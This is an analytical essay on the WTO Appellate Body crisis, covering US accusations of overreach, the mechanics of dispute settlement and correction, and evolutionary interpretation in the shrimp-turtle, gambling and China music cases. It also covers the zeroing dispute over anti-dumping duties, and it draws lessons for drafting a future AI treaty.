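# Expansive treaty interpretation and the WTO Appellate Body crisis: lessons for an AI treaty

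## How WTO rulings become binding and how governments can correct them

The Appellate Body was the appeals tribunal of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva-based body through which more than 160 governments set and enforce common trade rules. From 1995, its seven members heard appeals on points of law in disputes between those governments. The United States later accused it of adding new obligations to the treaties it was supposed to apply, and withheld consent to new appointments. By December 11, 2019, too few members remained to decide a case, and appeals stopped.

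The Appellate Body crisis is relevant to anyone drafting a treaty on artificial intelligence. The technology changes fast, so somebody would soon have to apply the treaty's words to systems its drafters never saw, and a government that disliked the result might respond as the United States did. How far the comparison holds depends on how WTO rulings took effect and what a government could do if it thought a ruling was wrong.

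### The American charges

The United States makes its case most fully in the *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that conducts American trade negotiations. Half of the report alleges that the Appellate Body broke procedural rules, and the other half alleges that it misread substantive ones.

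The summary lists seven breaches of procedure. According to USTR, the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let its members keep deciding cases after their terms had ended, reviewed facts when it was allowed to review only law, gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, told lower panels to treat its past rulings as binding, failed to make recommendations that the rules required, and commented on matters that belonged to other WTO bodies. In the main text, USTR also alleges an eighth breach, that the Appellate Body treated decisions of WTO members as guides to the treaties' meaning.

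Five of the six entries in the second half concern trade remedies, which are the extra duties or limits that a country may put on dumped goods, subsidized goods or sudden surges of imports. The sixth concerns the test for whether a product regulation discriminates against foreign goods.

This account argues one litigant's side. By USTR's own count, other members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of all WTO cases, and up to about 90 percent of the ones they pursued ended in a finding against it. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill 2021), written by two attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, is more detached. It covers the same complaints and also gives the replies that the tribunal was short of resources, that the treaty text is often vague, and that treaty interpretation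 always leaves some room for choice. The last reply matters most for the charge of overreach, because it is hard to say that a tribunal went beyond interpretation without some idea of what interpretation allows.

### What interpretation allows

International lawyers interpret treaties under the rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, the reader looks for the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the rest of the treaty, including its preamble and annexes. The reader also considers any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that shows they agree on it. Under Article 32, the reader may use the drafting history to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous, obscure or absurd.

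WTO tribunals follow the same method. The agreement that governs their work, the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), requires them to apply the "customary rules of interpretation of public international law". USTR accepts that the Vienna Convention reflects those rules, so the method itself was not in dispute. However, the method often fails to yield one answer, and the vagueness in trade treaties is sometimes deliberate. USTR quotes Peter Sutherland, a former head of the WTO, who wrote that gaps in the rules frequently hide points on which negotiators disagreed and chose "creative ambiguity" over deadlock. Sutherland wanted tribunals to resist supplying the missing precision. But a tribunal has to decide the case before it, and if the negotiators never agreed on the point, either ruling will look to one side like a new rule.

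Lawyers distinguish several practices that a critic might call "changing the treaty". One is evolutionary interpretation, which reads a term by its present meaning. For example, an 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan River for purposes of "commerce". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word covered only trade in goods. In 2009 the International Court of Justice used the word's modern meaning and held that Costa Rican boats could carry tourists.

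Gap-filling means supplying a rule where the treaty text has none. For example, the DSU gives Appellate Body members four-year terms, renewable once, but has no rule for cases still undecided when a member's term ends. The Appellate Body filled this gap with Rule 15 of its working procedures, which allowed a departing member to finish the case.

An amendment changes the treaty text itself and needs the parties' consent. For example, a 2017 amendment to TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, added an article that lets poor countries without a drug industry import generic medicines made under compulsory license.

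These distinctions are hard to apply, as the dispute over Rule 15 shows. Hart and Murrill explain that the DSU requires the Appellate Body to draw up working procedures, and that the Appellate Body read this requirement as authority to let its members finish their cases after their terms expired. The United States answered that only the WTO's members can appoint anyone to the Appellate Body, and that Rule 15 amounted to an appointment. Both sides were arguing about a point the DSU does not address.

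### A dispute from complaint to retaliation

Suppose Brazil believes that a US duty on its steel breaks WTO rules. Under the DSU, it must first ask for consultations. The United States has 10 days to reply and 30 days to start talking. If 60 days pass without a settlement, Brazil can ask for a panel, normally three people appointed for that one case. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), a meeting of all WTO members. The United States can block the request at the first meeting, but at the next the DSB sets up the panel unless everyone present agrees not to.

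The panel finds the facts, applies the treaties, and shows the parties a draft for comment. It should finish within six months, or nine at most, but few panels met these deadlines. USTR found that panels in cases the United States brought took an average of 330 days in the WTO's first years and 522 days between 2015 and 2020.

Either party may then appeal, but only on points of law. Three of the seven Appellate Body members hear the case and may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. The DSU normally gives them 60 days, and at most 90. The DSB cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so once no members were left to complete an appeal, a party could block a report by appealing it.

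A ruling becomes binding when the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopts it, and it binds only the parties to the dispute. Whether later panels must follow its reasoning is disputed. If the United States has lost, it must tell the DSB within 30 days what it intends to do, and it gets a "reasonable period" to bring its duty into line. If the parties cannot agree on the length of that period, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. If they disagree about whether the changes are sufficient, the question goes back to the original panel where possible.

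Brazil can retaliate only after all these steps. The two governments may first negotiate compensation, which in the WTO means lower tariffs on other goods, not a payment. If they can't agree, Brazil can ask the DSB for permission to raise its own duties on selected American products. There is no award for past harm, so the US loses nothing for the years in which the duty was in place. The WTO can authorize retaliation, but it cannot force a government to change its law.

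### Why governments gave up the veto

Before 1995, under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel report took effect only by consensus, so the losing side could block it by objecting. Hart and Murrill add that a respondent could also stop a panel from forming. The system still produced 126 reports, by USTR's count. The United States complained most about other countries' blocking.

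Negotiators saw well before the reform that the veto let a government block both the outcome of a dispute and the legal interpretation behind it. *Arrested norm development* (Lamp, 2025) quotes a 1988 paper in which the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, called the veto "illogical" because it let a party judge its own case. But the Community thought it "equally illogical" to remove the veto, because a government might then have obligations it had never accepted. A single yes-or-no vote on a panel report settled the dispute and approved the legal interpretation together, so a government could not block the interpretation without also blocking the outcome.

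One proposed compromise was "consensus minus two", under which every member except the disputing parties would decide whether to adopt a ruling. It reportedly came close to passing in the early 1980s. Critics said that a losing country would find an ally to object on its behalf, and that the plan excluded the governments that knew the case best.

The negotiators eventually chose reverse consensus. The DSB adopts a report unless every member present agrees to reject it, and since the winner is unlikely to reject a report in its favor, adoption is almost automatic. USTR noted that, as of early 2020, the DSB had never rejected a report. The change greatly benefited any government that expected to bring cases. Congress had made stronger enforcement of US rights a formal objective of the negotiations, and the United States went on to file 124 complaints by July 2021, more than any other member.

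Governments added an appeal stage because the losing party could no longer veto a bad panel report and needed some other protection against error. Canada, which argued for an appeal stage in 1990, said it would be needed only in "rare cases" where a panel had made a fundamental mistake. But parties appealed more than 60 percent of panel reports, and USTR treats this as a departure from what governments agreed. That seems unfair to the tribunal, because the DSU lets a party appeal any point of law, however minor, and the governments themselves filed the appeals.

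The negotiators also limited what rulings can do. Under Article 3.2 of the DSU, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations provided in the covered agreements", meaning the WTO treaties that the system enforces. Article 19.2 repeats this limit for panels and the Appellate Body by name, and the United States bases most of its case against the Appellate Body on these two provisions.

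The rule against adding to members' obligations is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Article 3.2 also says that the system serves to "clarify the existing provisions" of the treaties, and the DSU contains no test for telling a clarification from an addition. Second, GATT members adopted nearly the same rule in 1982, when a government that thought a panel had added to its obligations could refuse the report. The WTO kept this wording in 1995 but removed the veto. From then on, the Appellate Body had the final say on whether its own rulings added to members' obligations, unless the members stepped in together.

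### How members can overrule a reading

The WTO's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement, gives members two formal ways of doing so.

Under Article IX:2, only the Ministerial Conference and the General Council, the two bodies in which all members sit, may adopt an authoritative interpretation. For the main trade agreements, they need a recommendation from the council in charge of the agreement and then the votes of three-quarters of all members, not just those present. With 164 members in 2021, that meant 123 governments. Members may not use this power to get around the rules on amendment.

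Lamp found that WTO members had not adopted a single authoritative interpretation in thirty years. There had been only two formal proposals, one from the European Communities in 1999 and one from South Korea in 2020, and neither responded to a ruling. The United States blocked the first, arguing that it was an amendment. The formal three-quarters threshold is also somewhat misleading, because WTO members have avoided contested votes and decide by consensus, which lets any member block an interpretation.

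The United States intended some of this. Andrew Stoler, a senior US negotiator at the time, told Lamp that Washington feared developing countries would use their numbers to undo the new agreements through interpretation, so it wanted Article IX drafted "to ensure they would not be usable". This is one participant's recollection from years later, but the drafts support it. The December 1991 text only gave members authority to interpret the agreements, with majority voting as the default. Negotiators later added the three-quarters threshold, the requirement for a council recommendation and the bar on disguised amendments. This history complicates USTR's complaint about unaccountable judges, since the United States had wanted one of the means of correcting them to be unusable.

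The United States itself now wants to use Article IX:2. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes a US proposal for an interpretation that would make the treaties' national-security exceptions self-judging, so that a panel would note a government's claim of security interests without reviewing it. Naidu, of the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, treats this as a use that the text provides for.

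Amending the rules under Article X takes more steps. Members spend at least 90 days seeking consensus on whether to send a proposed change to governments for acceptance, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can send it. The number of governments that must accept it depends on the provision. Every member must accept a change to a few core rules, including Articles IX and X. Changing the DSU takes consensus. For most other rules, acceptance by two-thirds of members is enough, but an amendment that alters rights and obligations binds only the members that accept it.

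Because of that last condition, a country that had gained from the Appellate Body's reading could decline an amendment reversing it and keep relying on the old text. The Ministerial Conference can, by a three-quarters vote, tell a holdout to accept the amendment, leave the WTO or ask permission to stay, but it is hard to imagine members expelling a large trading power over a point of anti-dumping law.

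WTO members have also rarely amended the rules. When the TRIPS amendment on medicines took effect in January 2017, the WTO's Director-General said it was the first amendment to WTO multilateral law (IP-Watch, 2017). Members had agreed on the text in December 2005, so a change they all supported took eleven years to come into force.

Governments also have a less formal route under the Vienna Convention, which makes a later agreement among the parties count in interpretation whatever its form. In 2012, in a case about US labeling rules for tuna, the Appellate Body treated a decision of the WTO's committee on product standards as such an agreement. It reasoned that all members sit on the committee and had adopted the decision by consensus. USTR's eighth procedural complaint is about this treatment of the decision. The US said that members had never meant their committee papers to have that legal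 effect.

The effect was to discourage dialogue between governments and judges, because governments were willing to exchange views but not if a tribunal might read them. Lamp describes committees that agreed on the substance of a document but could not adopt it because members disagreed over whether to attach a disclaimer of legal effect. A working group of anti-dumping officials gave up drafting recommendations and met for the last time in October 2015. Officials in a successor group would talk only if nobody kept minutes.

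### Easy to make, hard to undo

| Decision | Agreement required | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a ruling | None beyond the winner's refusal to reject it | No report refused as of early 2020 |
| Adopt an authoritative interpretation | Three-quarters of all members; in practice, consensus | None in the WTO's first thirty years |
| Amend most trade rules | Acceptance by two-thirds, binding only those that accept if rights or duties change | First in force in 2017 |
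| Amend the DSU | Consensus | None |

Under the GATT, a government that disagreed with a tribunal's interpretation could block it by objecting when the report came up for adoption. Under the WTO, as Lamp points out, the government has to start a separate procedure, propose an interpretation to replace the tribunal's, and persuade nearly all the other members, including those that benefit from the ruling. WTO negotiators expect concessions to be reciprocated, so those members can ask for something in return, while the government that lost thinks it already gave something up for the right at issue when the treaty was made. Lamp regards the design as an overcorrection because it replaced the loser's veto over a ruling with a winner's veto over rejecting it.

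If the losing side could easily cancel an interpretation, it would in effect regain its old veto, and weaker countries would have the most to fear. Some members raised this objection in 2002 and 2003, when the United States and Chile proposed letting the two parties to a dispute agree to delete passages from a ruling, or letting the DSB adopt a report only in part. These members expected powerful countries to pressure small ones that had won cases against them.

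WTO members did not adopt the proposals. USTR's web page *U.S. Trade Representative Report on the WTO Appellate Body* lists three more papers, from 2005 and 2006, in which the United States sought "additional guidance" for the tribunals, including one on the proper approach to interpretation. However, reverse consensus had never covered appointments to the Appellate Body. The DSB made these by ordinary consensus, so any one WTO member could block them.

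## Old treaty terms applied to new facts: sea turtles, online gambling and digital music

The Appellate Body most clearly had to apply old treaty terms to new facts in three disputes, about shrimp, gambling and recorded music. In the shrimp and music cases, it openly reasoned that what a treaty term covers can change over time. The gambling ruling depended instead on which category of services gambling had belonged to when the treaty was made, even though the case involved the internet.

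### Sea turtles as a natural resource

Article XX of the GATT, drafted in the 1940s, lists exceptions to the trade rules. Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", provided the government also restricts production or consumption at home. The United States relied on it to defend Section 609, a law that banned shrimp imports from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting sea turtles. To be certified, a country usually had to make its trawlers carry turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets.

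India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought the complaint. India, Pakistan and Thailand argued that "exhaustible" resources were finite ones such as minerals, which are used up unit by unit, and noted that delegates in 1946 had discussed manganese. If every natural resource counted as exhaustible, they said, the word would be redundant. Malaysia added that living creatures belonged under paragraph (b), which covers measures "necessary" to protect animal life and is harder to satisfy.

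The Appellate Body rejected these arguments in an October 1998 report. It first noted that the text does not mention minerals and that a species able to reproduce can still die out. It then held that an interpreter must read the 1940s wording "in the light of contemporary concerns of the community of nations" about the environment. It relied on the preamble to the WTO's 1994 founding treaty, which endorsed sustainable development. It called the term "natural resources" "by definition, evolutionary", a phrase borrowed from a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice. To establish the modern meaning, it cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and other environmental texts that refer to living resources. The United States had not signed that convention, though three of the four complainants had ratified it.

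The evolutionary reading probably mattered less to the outcome than the Appellate Body's language suggests. GATT members had adopted two panel reports, in 1982 and 1988, that treated fish as an exhaustible natural resource, and the Appellate Body found nothing in the drafting history to show that the drafters meant to exclude living things. It could have reached the same result on those grounds alone. It also relied on evolutionary interpretation but, as Gokhale (2025) points out, gave no test for deciding which terms are "generic" enough to evolve, so a litigant could argue that the meaning of almost any term has evolved.

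The United States still lost, because the opening clause of Article XX forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination in the way a measure is applied. It had given fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adopt the devices, and everyone else four months. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with some exporters but not with the complainants. Countries that were denied certification received no formal notice, no reasons and no appeal.

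The United States then revised its guidelines and opened talks with Asian governments but kept the import ban. Malaysia complained again, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States.

### Protests from the winners

The DSB adopted the shrimp report on November 6, 1998. The four complainants had won and wanted the United States to comply, but according to the WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (1998), they also accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its authority.

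Thailand called the evolutionary approach a formula for adding to or diminishing members' rights and obligations, which the DSU forbids. Its representative suggested that the Appellate Body might soon find human beings to be exhaustible natural resources. India argued that using "contemporary concerns" to change the meaning of the words amounted to an amendment or an authoritative interpretation, which only the members could adopt. Thailand, Pakistan and India said that the reading made paragraph (b) meaningless, since a government would always choose the easier test in paragraph (g).

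Mexico also rejected the reading. Hong Kong said it respected the ruling but had understood the text differently. The Philippines objected to the use of outside treaties and warned that governments would become more cautious about signing environmental agreements if these could affect their position in the WTO.

Besides the method, these governments worried that the ruling might let a large importer set conditions on how other countries produced their goods. *The Seduction of the Appellate Body*, a law review article on the shrimp rulings, makes the same objection in its abstract, which describes the interpretation as letting wealthy nations with large markets impose their own environmental policies.

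Even more delegations objected to the report's ruling on amicus briefs, which are legal arguments from outsiders to a case. Environmental groups had sent some to the panel. Article 13 of the DSU gives panels a right to "seek" information, and the panel had concluded that it could not accept information it had not sought. The Appellate Body reversed this, calling the panel's reading "unnecessarily formal and technical". Thailand, Pakistan, Malaysia, India, Brazil, Mexico and Japan disagreed. Brazil pointed out that "seek" does not mean "accept" in English, French or Spanish. Thailand complained that campaign groups could now make submissions when WTO members outside the dispute could not.

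The textual case against the amicus ruling was stronger than the case against the turtle reading, although the amicus ruling had nothing to do with meanings changing over time. Members also kept arguing about the amicus ruling. In November 2000, after the Appellate Body issued a procedure for outside briefs in an asbestos case, they held a special meeting of the General Council, and its chairman told the Appellate Body to use "extreme caution".

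The complainants could not reject the reasoning without rejecting a report in their favor. The United States, the losing party, said it was "pleased" with the interpretation covering sea turtles and the ruling on amicus briefs, and approvingly quoted the passage on contemporary concerns. It disputed only the finding that it had discriminated.

### Gambling as a recreational service

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each member lists in a schedule the service sectors it agrees to open and any limits it wants to keep. The United States' 1994 schedule did not mention gambling, but it listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" and entered "None" under limits on cross-border supply.

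By 2003, companies in Antigua and Barbuda were taking bets from Americans over the internet, in breach of US federal laws such as the Wire Act. Antigua complained that the United States had promised to open this market. The United States replied that its schedule of commitments excluded "sporting" services, and that this term included gambling.

The panel consulted thirteen dictionary definitions and decided that the ordinary meaning of "sporting" did not include gambling. It also relied on the French and Spanish equivalents, although the US schedule is authentic only in English. In its 2005 report, the Appellate Body criticized this approach as too mechanical. It found that "sporting" could either include or exclude gambling, and looked for other evidence of what WTO members had jointly intended.

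Some of that evidence came from other countries' schedules, several of which used United Nations classification codes under which sporting services did not include gambling. The rest came from W/120, a list of service sectors that the GATT's secretariat had circulated during the negotiations and linked to the UN codes. The US schedule did not cite the codes, but it generally followed the list's structure and wording. The panel had treated W/120 as an agreement among the parties, but the Appellate Body disagreed because the United States and others had said at the time that the list would not bind them to particular definitions. The Appellate Body used the list only as drafting history, and concluded that gambling belonged under "other recreational services".

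The question was what the entry had covered in 1994, not whether its meaning had since evolved. Once gambling fell within a commitment on cross-border supply, that commitment also covered online betting.

Another part of the ruling can more plausibly be called expansive. The GATS bars limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of" quotas, monopolies, exclusive suppliers or economic needs tests. American law banned remote gambling without setting a number, but the Appellate Body treated the ban as in effect a quota of zero. The United States objected that this ignored the words "in the form of". Irwin and Weiler (2008) agreed with the result but thought the reasoning suffered from "a textual fetish and a policy phobia", which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that the Appellate Body was activist.

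The Appellate Body accepted the US argument that its federal gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals, one of the exceptions in the GATS. The defense failed only because the United States had not shown that those laws applied equally to foreign and domestic companies, since another statute appeared to let American firms take remote bets on horse races. USTR described this as one narrow issue and said it would not ask Congress to weaken the restrictions. Public Citizen (2005), an American consumer group, protested that the ruling bound the whole gambling sector even if US negotiators had never intended that.

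### Withdrawing the commitment

An arbitrator gave the United States until April 3, 2006 to comply. The United States did not open the market, and argued that its horse-racing laws already treated foreign and domestic companies alike. A second panel rejected this argument in March 2007. On May 4, the United States announced that it would use Article XXI of the GATS to remove gambling from its schedule of commitments.

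*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints what governments said at the DSB later that month. The United States argued that federal law had banned bets by wire since at least the early 1960s, that nobody had raised gambling in the negotiations, and that the original panel had acknowledged that the commitment seemed unintentional. Antigua called the withdrawal "astounding and unprecedented". It criticized a system that let a government lose a long case and then cancel the commitment it had broken. It urged every other member to claim compensation to make the process as difficult as possible. The European Communities regretted the American decision but said that Article XXI was the right procedure.

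Article XXI lets a member change its own schedule without a vote. The member gives notice and negotiates compensation with any affected member that files a claim. If they cannot agree, the claimant can go to arbitration. If the member then changes its schedule without complying with the award, the claimants that took part in the arbitration can withdraw equivalent benefits from it.

By December 2007 the United States had reached agreements with the European Communities, Canada and Japan, but not with Antigua. As compensation, it offered the three commitments in other services, including warehousing, technical testing, and research and development, rather than cash.

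Antigua had meanwhile asked for permission to retaliate, claiming losses of $3.4 billion a year. The United States said the losses were $500,000 at most. On December 21, 2007, the arbitrators set them at $21 million a year. This was far below Antigua's claim mainly because the arbitrators assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races. They also let Antigua retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights, because trade barriers from such a small economy would hardly affect the United States.

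The DSB authorized this retaliation in January 2013, but Antigua does not appear to have used it. In 2018 Antigua told the DSB that the United States had still failed to settle, and no settlement appears to have followed.

### Music without discs

When China joined the WTO in 2001, its services schedule included "sound recording distribution services". The United States complained in 2007 about Chinese restrictions on foreign publications, films and music. According to *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009), one question was whether this entry covered music delivered electronically or only music on physical media such as CDs. The United States argued that it covered both, while China argued that it covered only physical products.

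The Appellate Body agreed with the United States. In its report *China* (2009), it found the words "sound recording" and "distribution" "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It reasoned that WTO commitments have no end date, and that if each entry kept the meaning it had when a country signed, two countries with identical entries could have different obligations because they had joined in different years. It cited its own turtle ruling and the San Juan River judgment from earlier that year.

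The music ruling was arguably a bolder use of the method than the turtle ruling, because it enlarged one country's negotiated concession rather than an exception open to every member. China's complaint was fairly weak on the facts, since companies were already selling music downloads in 2001 and China could have excluded them from its schedule. But the ruling's reasoning would also apply to a service that nobody had invented when a country negotiated its schedule.

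The United States had defended the reading on appeal, and USTR called the overall ruling "a big win". The DSB adopted the ruling in January 2010. China amended most of the disputed rules, and in 2012 it reached an understanding with the United States on cinema films.

### Why the United States objected less

The primary sources support the hypothesis that the United States objected less persistently to openly evolutionary readings than to the trade-remedy rulings. It praised the turtle reading and had asked for the music reading. USTR's 2020 report has no heading for any of the three disputes, and most of its substantive complaints concern trade remedies, including the rulings against zeroing, an American method of calculating anti-dumping duties.

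The United States probably approved of both readings because it gained from them. The turtle ruling gave it more room to restrict imports, and the music ruling gave its companies a claim to a larger market. Hart and Murrill note that USTR also raised concerns in several cases the United States had won, for example over missed deadlines, so self-interest does not explain everything. But neither evolutionary reading imposed a new burden on the United States, so its approval is weak evidence that it would have tolerated the method when it lost.

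The gambling case is the closest thing to a test, because the Appellate Body found an obligation that the United States said it had never accepted. The United States objected at once and never opened its market, but it withdrew the commitment rather than disabling the Appellate Body. The stakes were small, and the GATS allowed it to withdraw lawfully without other members' votes. The anti-dumping rules at issue in the zeroing dispute have no equivalent provision.

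The Asian exporters' behavior also suggests that dislike of expansive interpretation was not enough to cause a breakdown. In 1998 Thailand and India accused the Appellate Body of adding to members' obligations, much as USTR did in 2020, but neither country used its power to block appointments in protest.

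## Zeroing: the ban on a US method of calculating anti-dumping duties

The United States fought longest over zeroing, a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that tends to raise them. The WTO's anti-dumping rules do not mention zeroing, but between 2001 and 2016 the Appellate Body inferred a ban from other provisions, one kind of calculation at a time. The dispute did not involve new technology or words changing their meaning. By January 2007, according to Prusa and Vermulst (2009), governments had litigated zeroing more than any other subject in the WTO's history.

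### How zeroing raises a duty

A company dumps a product when it sells the product abroad for less than it charges at home. Trade lawyers call the home price the "normal value" and the difference between it and a lower export price the "margin of dumping". If dumped goods injure an industry in the importing country, that country may charge an extra duty of up to that margin.

Suppose a Canadian sawmill charges 100 for a load of lumber at home and sells four loads in the United States at different prices.

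| Export price | Normal value minus export price | Same difference with zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | −10 | 0 |
| 120 | −20 | 0 |
| Total: 400 | 0 | 30 |

Without zeroing, the differences cancel out and the margin is zero. With zeroing, the authority counts the difference on each sale above normal value as zero instead of as a negative number. The differences then total 30 on export sales worth 400, a margin of 7.5 percent.

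Exporters consider this a distortion because the sawmill charged an average of 100 in both countries. Under zeroing, a company whose export prices vary around its home price will always have a dumping margin. USTR answers that the cheap sales were dumped and that the expensive ones do not make up for the harm. Importers pay the duty, so offsetting the sales would also let an importer that bought at 80 escape it because another importer paid 120.

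Zeroing can also determine whether any duty is imposed, because an authority must end its investigation if the margin is below 2 percent.

The US Department of Commerce calculates dumping margins at two stages. In the original investigation, it decides whether a company is dumping and sets importers' deposit rate. In later annual reviews, it calculates the final duty on goods already imported. Commerce zeroed at both stages, and much of the litigation was about whether a ban at one stage also covered the other.

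### What the treaty text leaves open

The relevant treaty is the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, which trade lawyers call the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Article 2.4.2 allows three ways of comparing prices:

- **Average to average.** The authority compares an average normal value with an average of the prices of "all comparable export transactions".
- **Transaction to transaction.** It compares individual home sales with individual export sales.
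- **Average to individual.** It compares an average normal value with individual export prices. It may do this only if export prices differ significantly among buyers, regions or periods, and if it explains why the other two methods cannot deal with the differences. This exception is meant for "targeted dumping", in which a company sells cheaply to some customers and hides this with high prices elsewhere.

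The article contains no rule for combining the results when an authority makes several comparisons. Even the average-to-average method can involve several comparisons, because authorities often calculate a separate average for each model of a product. Suppose the sawmill's loads at 80 and 90 were one grade of lumber and those at 110 and 120 another, with a home price of 100 for both. The averages are 85 and 115. If Commerce counts the result for the expensive grade as zero, the margin is again 7.5 percent. If all four loads were the same grade, their average would equal the home price and there would be nothing to zero.

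Article 2.4.2 also refers to "the investigation phase", so it is unclear whether the article covers annual reviews. Article 2.4 requires a "fair comparison" between home and export prices, but its detail deals with matters such as taxes and conditions of sale.

The history partly supports both sides. USTR points out that both the European Communities and the United States zeroed before and after the 1994 agreement, which makes it hard to believe that they knowingly agreed to a ban. But the agreement changed how Commerce compared prices. Until 1995, according to the US Court of International Trade, Commerce compared average normal values with individual export prices in both investigations and reviews. Article 2.4.2 made this method an exception in investigations. Zeroing between models would have reversed part of exporting countries' gain from this change.

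### How the ban spread

The first zeroing case was India's complaint about European duties on cotton bed linen. In March 2001, in *EC–Bed Linen*, the Appellate Body ruled against zeroing between models in average-to-average comparisons. It relied on the word "all" in "all comparable export transactions", reasoning that an authority that zeroes a model has not fully counted that model's export prices. The European Communities then became one of the main complainants against the United States.

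Canada won a similar ruling against Commerce in 2004, in *US–Softwood Lumber V*. The Appellate Body now read "all comparable export transactions" together with "margins of dumping", and concluded that a margin had to be calculated for the "product as a whole", not a single model. USTR objects that the phrase "product as a whole" appears nowhere in the agreement. The ruling was still narrow, because the Appellate Body expressly left the other two comparison methods undecided.

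In April 2006, in *US–Zeroing (EC)*, the Appellate Body reversed a panel that had allowed Commerce to use zeroing in annual reviews. It relied on Article 9.3, under which a duty may not exceed the margin of dumping. It held that a margin applies to an exporter as a whole rather than to a single sale, so the total duties on an exporter's goods could not exceed that exporter's overall margin. In the lumber example, zeroing would let Commerce collect 30 on the two cheap loads although the sawmill's overall margin was zero.

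Four months later, the Appellate Body extended the ban to transaction-to-transaction comparisons. Commerce had responded to its 2004 defeat by recalculating the lumber margins sale by sale, with zeroing. The word "all" does not appear in this part of Article 2.4.2, so the Appellate Body relied on the plural "export prices", which it took to mean that every result counts. It added that if authorities could zero under the ordinary methods, they could catch targeted dumping without the exception. It also held that zeroing was not a "fair comparison" under Article 2.4.

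In January 2007, in *US–Zeroing (Japan)*, the Appellate Body ruled against zeroing as a general practice, both in transaction-to-transaction comparisons and in reviews. USTR shows that the Appellate Body's reasons had changed. In 2004 it had read "all comparable export transactions" as covering every model of the product, but in 2007 it read the phrase as covering only the sales within one model. The panel in the Japanese case had already complained of "no explanation of this shift" from a reading of one comparison method to a general ban.

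The Appellate Body's reasoning was inconsistent, but this undermines its results less than USTR suggests. If a margin belongs to an exporter, the earlier rulings were also right, though for a different reason than the one the Appellate Body gave. Still, the changes in reasoning suggest that it began with a few specific words in the text and looked for a broader principle once cases arose in which those words were missing.

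The United States kept asking the Appellate Body to reconsider. In *US–Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, a 2008 case brought by Mexico, it urged the Appellate Body to keep "an open mind" and cited the expert panelists and academics who disagreed with the ban. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Zeroing (DS344) Appeal* (2008) reprints this plea. The Appellate Body again ruled against zeroing in reviews and criticized the panel for departing from earlier Appellate Body rulings, which started a separate argument about precedent.

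In *US–Continued Zeroing*, decided in February 2009, the European Communities challenged the continued use of zeroing in 18 sets of duties. The panel said it generally found the earlier panels' reasoning in favor of zeroing persuasive, but it ruled against the United States. The Appellate Body also ruled against the United States, but it did not share the panel's doubts.

### Zeroing to catch targeted dumping

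The remaining question was whether zeroing was allowed under the average-to-individual exception. In 2008 the Appellate Body had noted that it had not yet ruled on this, and there was a serious argument for allowing it. If an authority compares an average normal value with every export price and lets the differences offset each other, it gets the same total as it would by comparing averages, so without zeroing the exception seems to achieve nothing. In the lumber example, both methods give zero.

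South Korea brought the issue to the Appellate Body in *US–Washing Machines*, decided in September 2016. The majority answered that the exception still has a purpose if the authority applies it only to the sales that form the suspicious pattern. But they held that the authority must let high prices offset low ones within that group.

Suppose the sawmill's sales at 80, 90 and 110 form the pattern, and the sale at 120 does not. Under the majority's method, the amount of dumping is 20 plus 10 minus 10, or 20. Dividing this by total export sales of 400 gives a margin of 5 percent. With zeroing inside the pattern, the amount is 30 and the margin is 7.5 percent.

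One member dissented, in an opinion reprinted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A Defense of Zeroing* (2016). The member argued that the majority's method would let expensive sales "re-mask" the dumping that the exception was supposed to expose. The sentence that creates the exception refers to "individual export transactions" and contains no instruction to add up all the results. The French version, which refers to transactions "taken individually", supports the same reading. The dissenter thought that reading the sentence to allow zeroing was permissible, and better than the majority's reading.

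The majority's position is also somewhat awkward on its own terms, because it let an authority disregard sales outside the pattern, even high-priced ones, but not high-priced sales inside it. There may be a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but the treaty text does not clearly require it.

### The rule on permissible interpretations

Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires panels to interpret the agreement by the customary rules of treaty interpretation, meaning those of the Vienna Convention. If a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", the panel must accept a national measure that rests on one of them.

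USTR says this rule was key to getting the rest of the agreement accepted. It quotes the Statement of Administrative Action, in which the US government told Congress in 1994 that the rule would stop panels from rewriting the agreement "under the guise of legal interpretation". The statement is evidence only of how the US government understood the rule, but it predates any WTO ruling on zeroing.

In *US–Continued Zeroing*, the Appellate Body accepted that the Vienna Convention rules might leave a range of meanings, and that a panel must then uphold a measure that falls within the range. However, it regarded interpretation as a way of narrowing down meanings, and said that the rules could not produce interpretations "with mutually contradictory results". In its view, the agreement required exporter-wide margins, so the American reading, which contradicted this, was not permissible.

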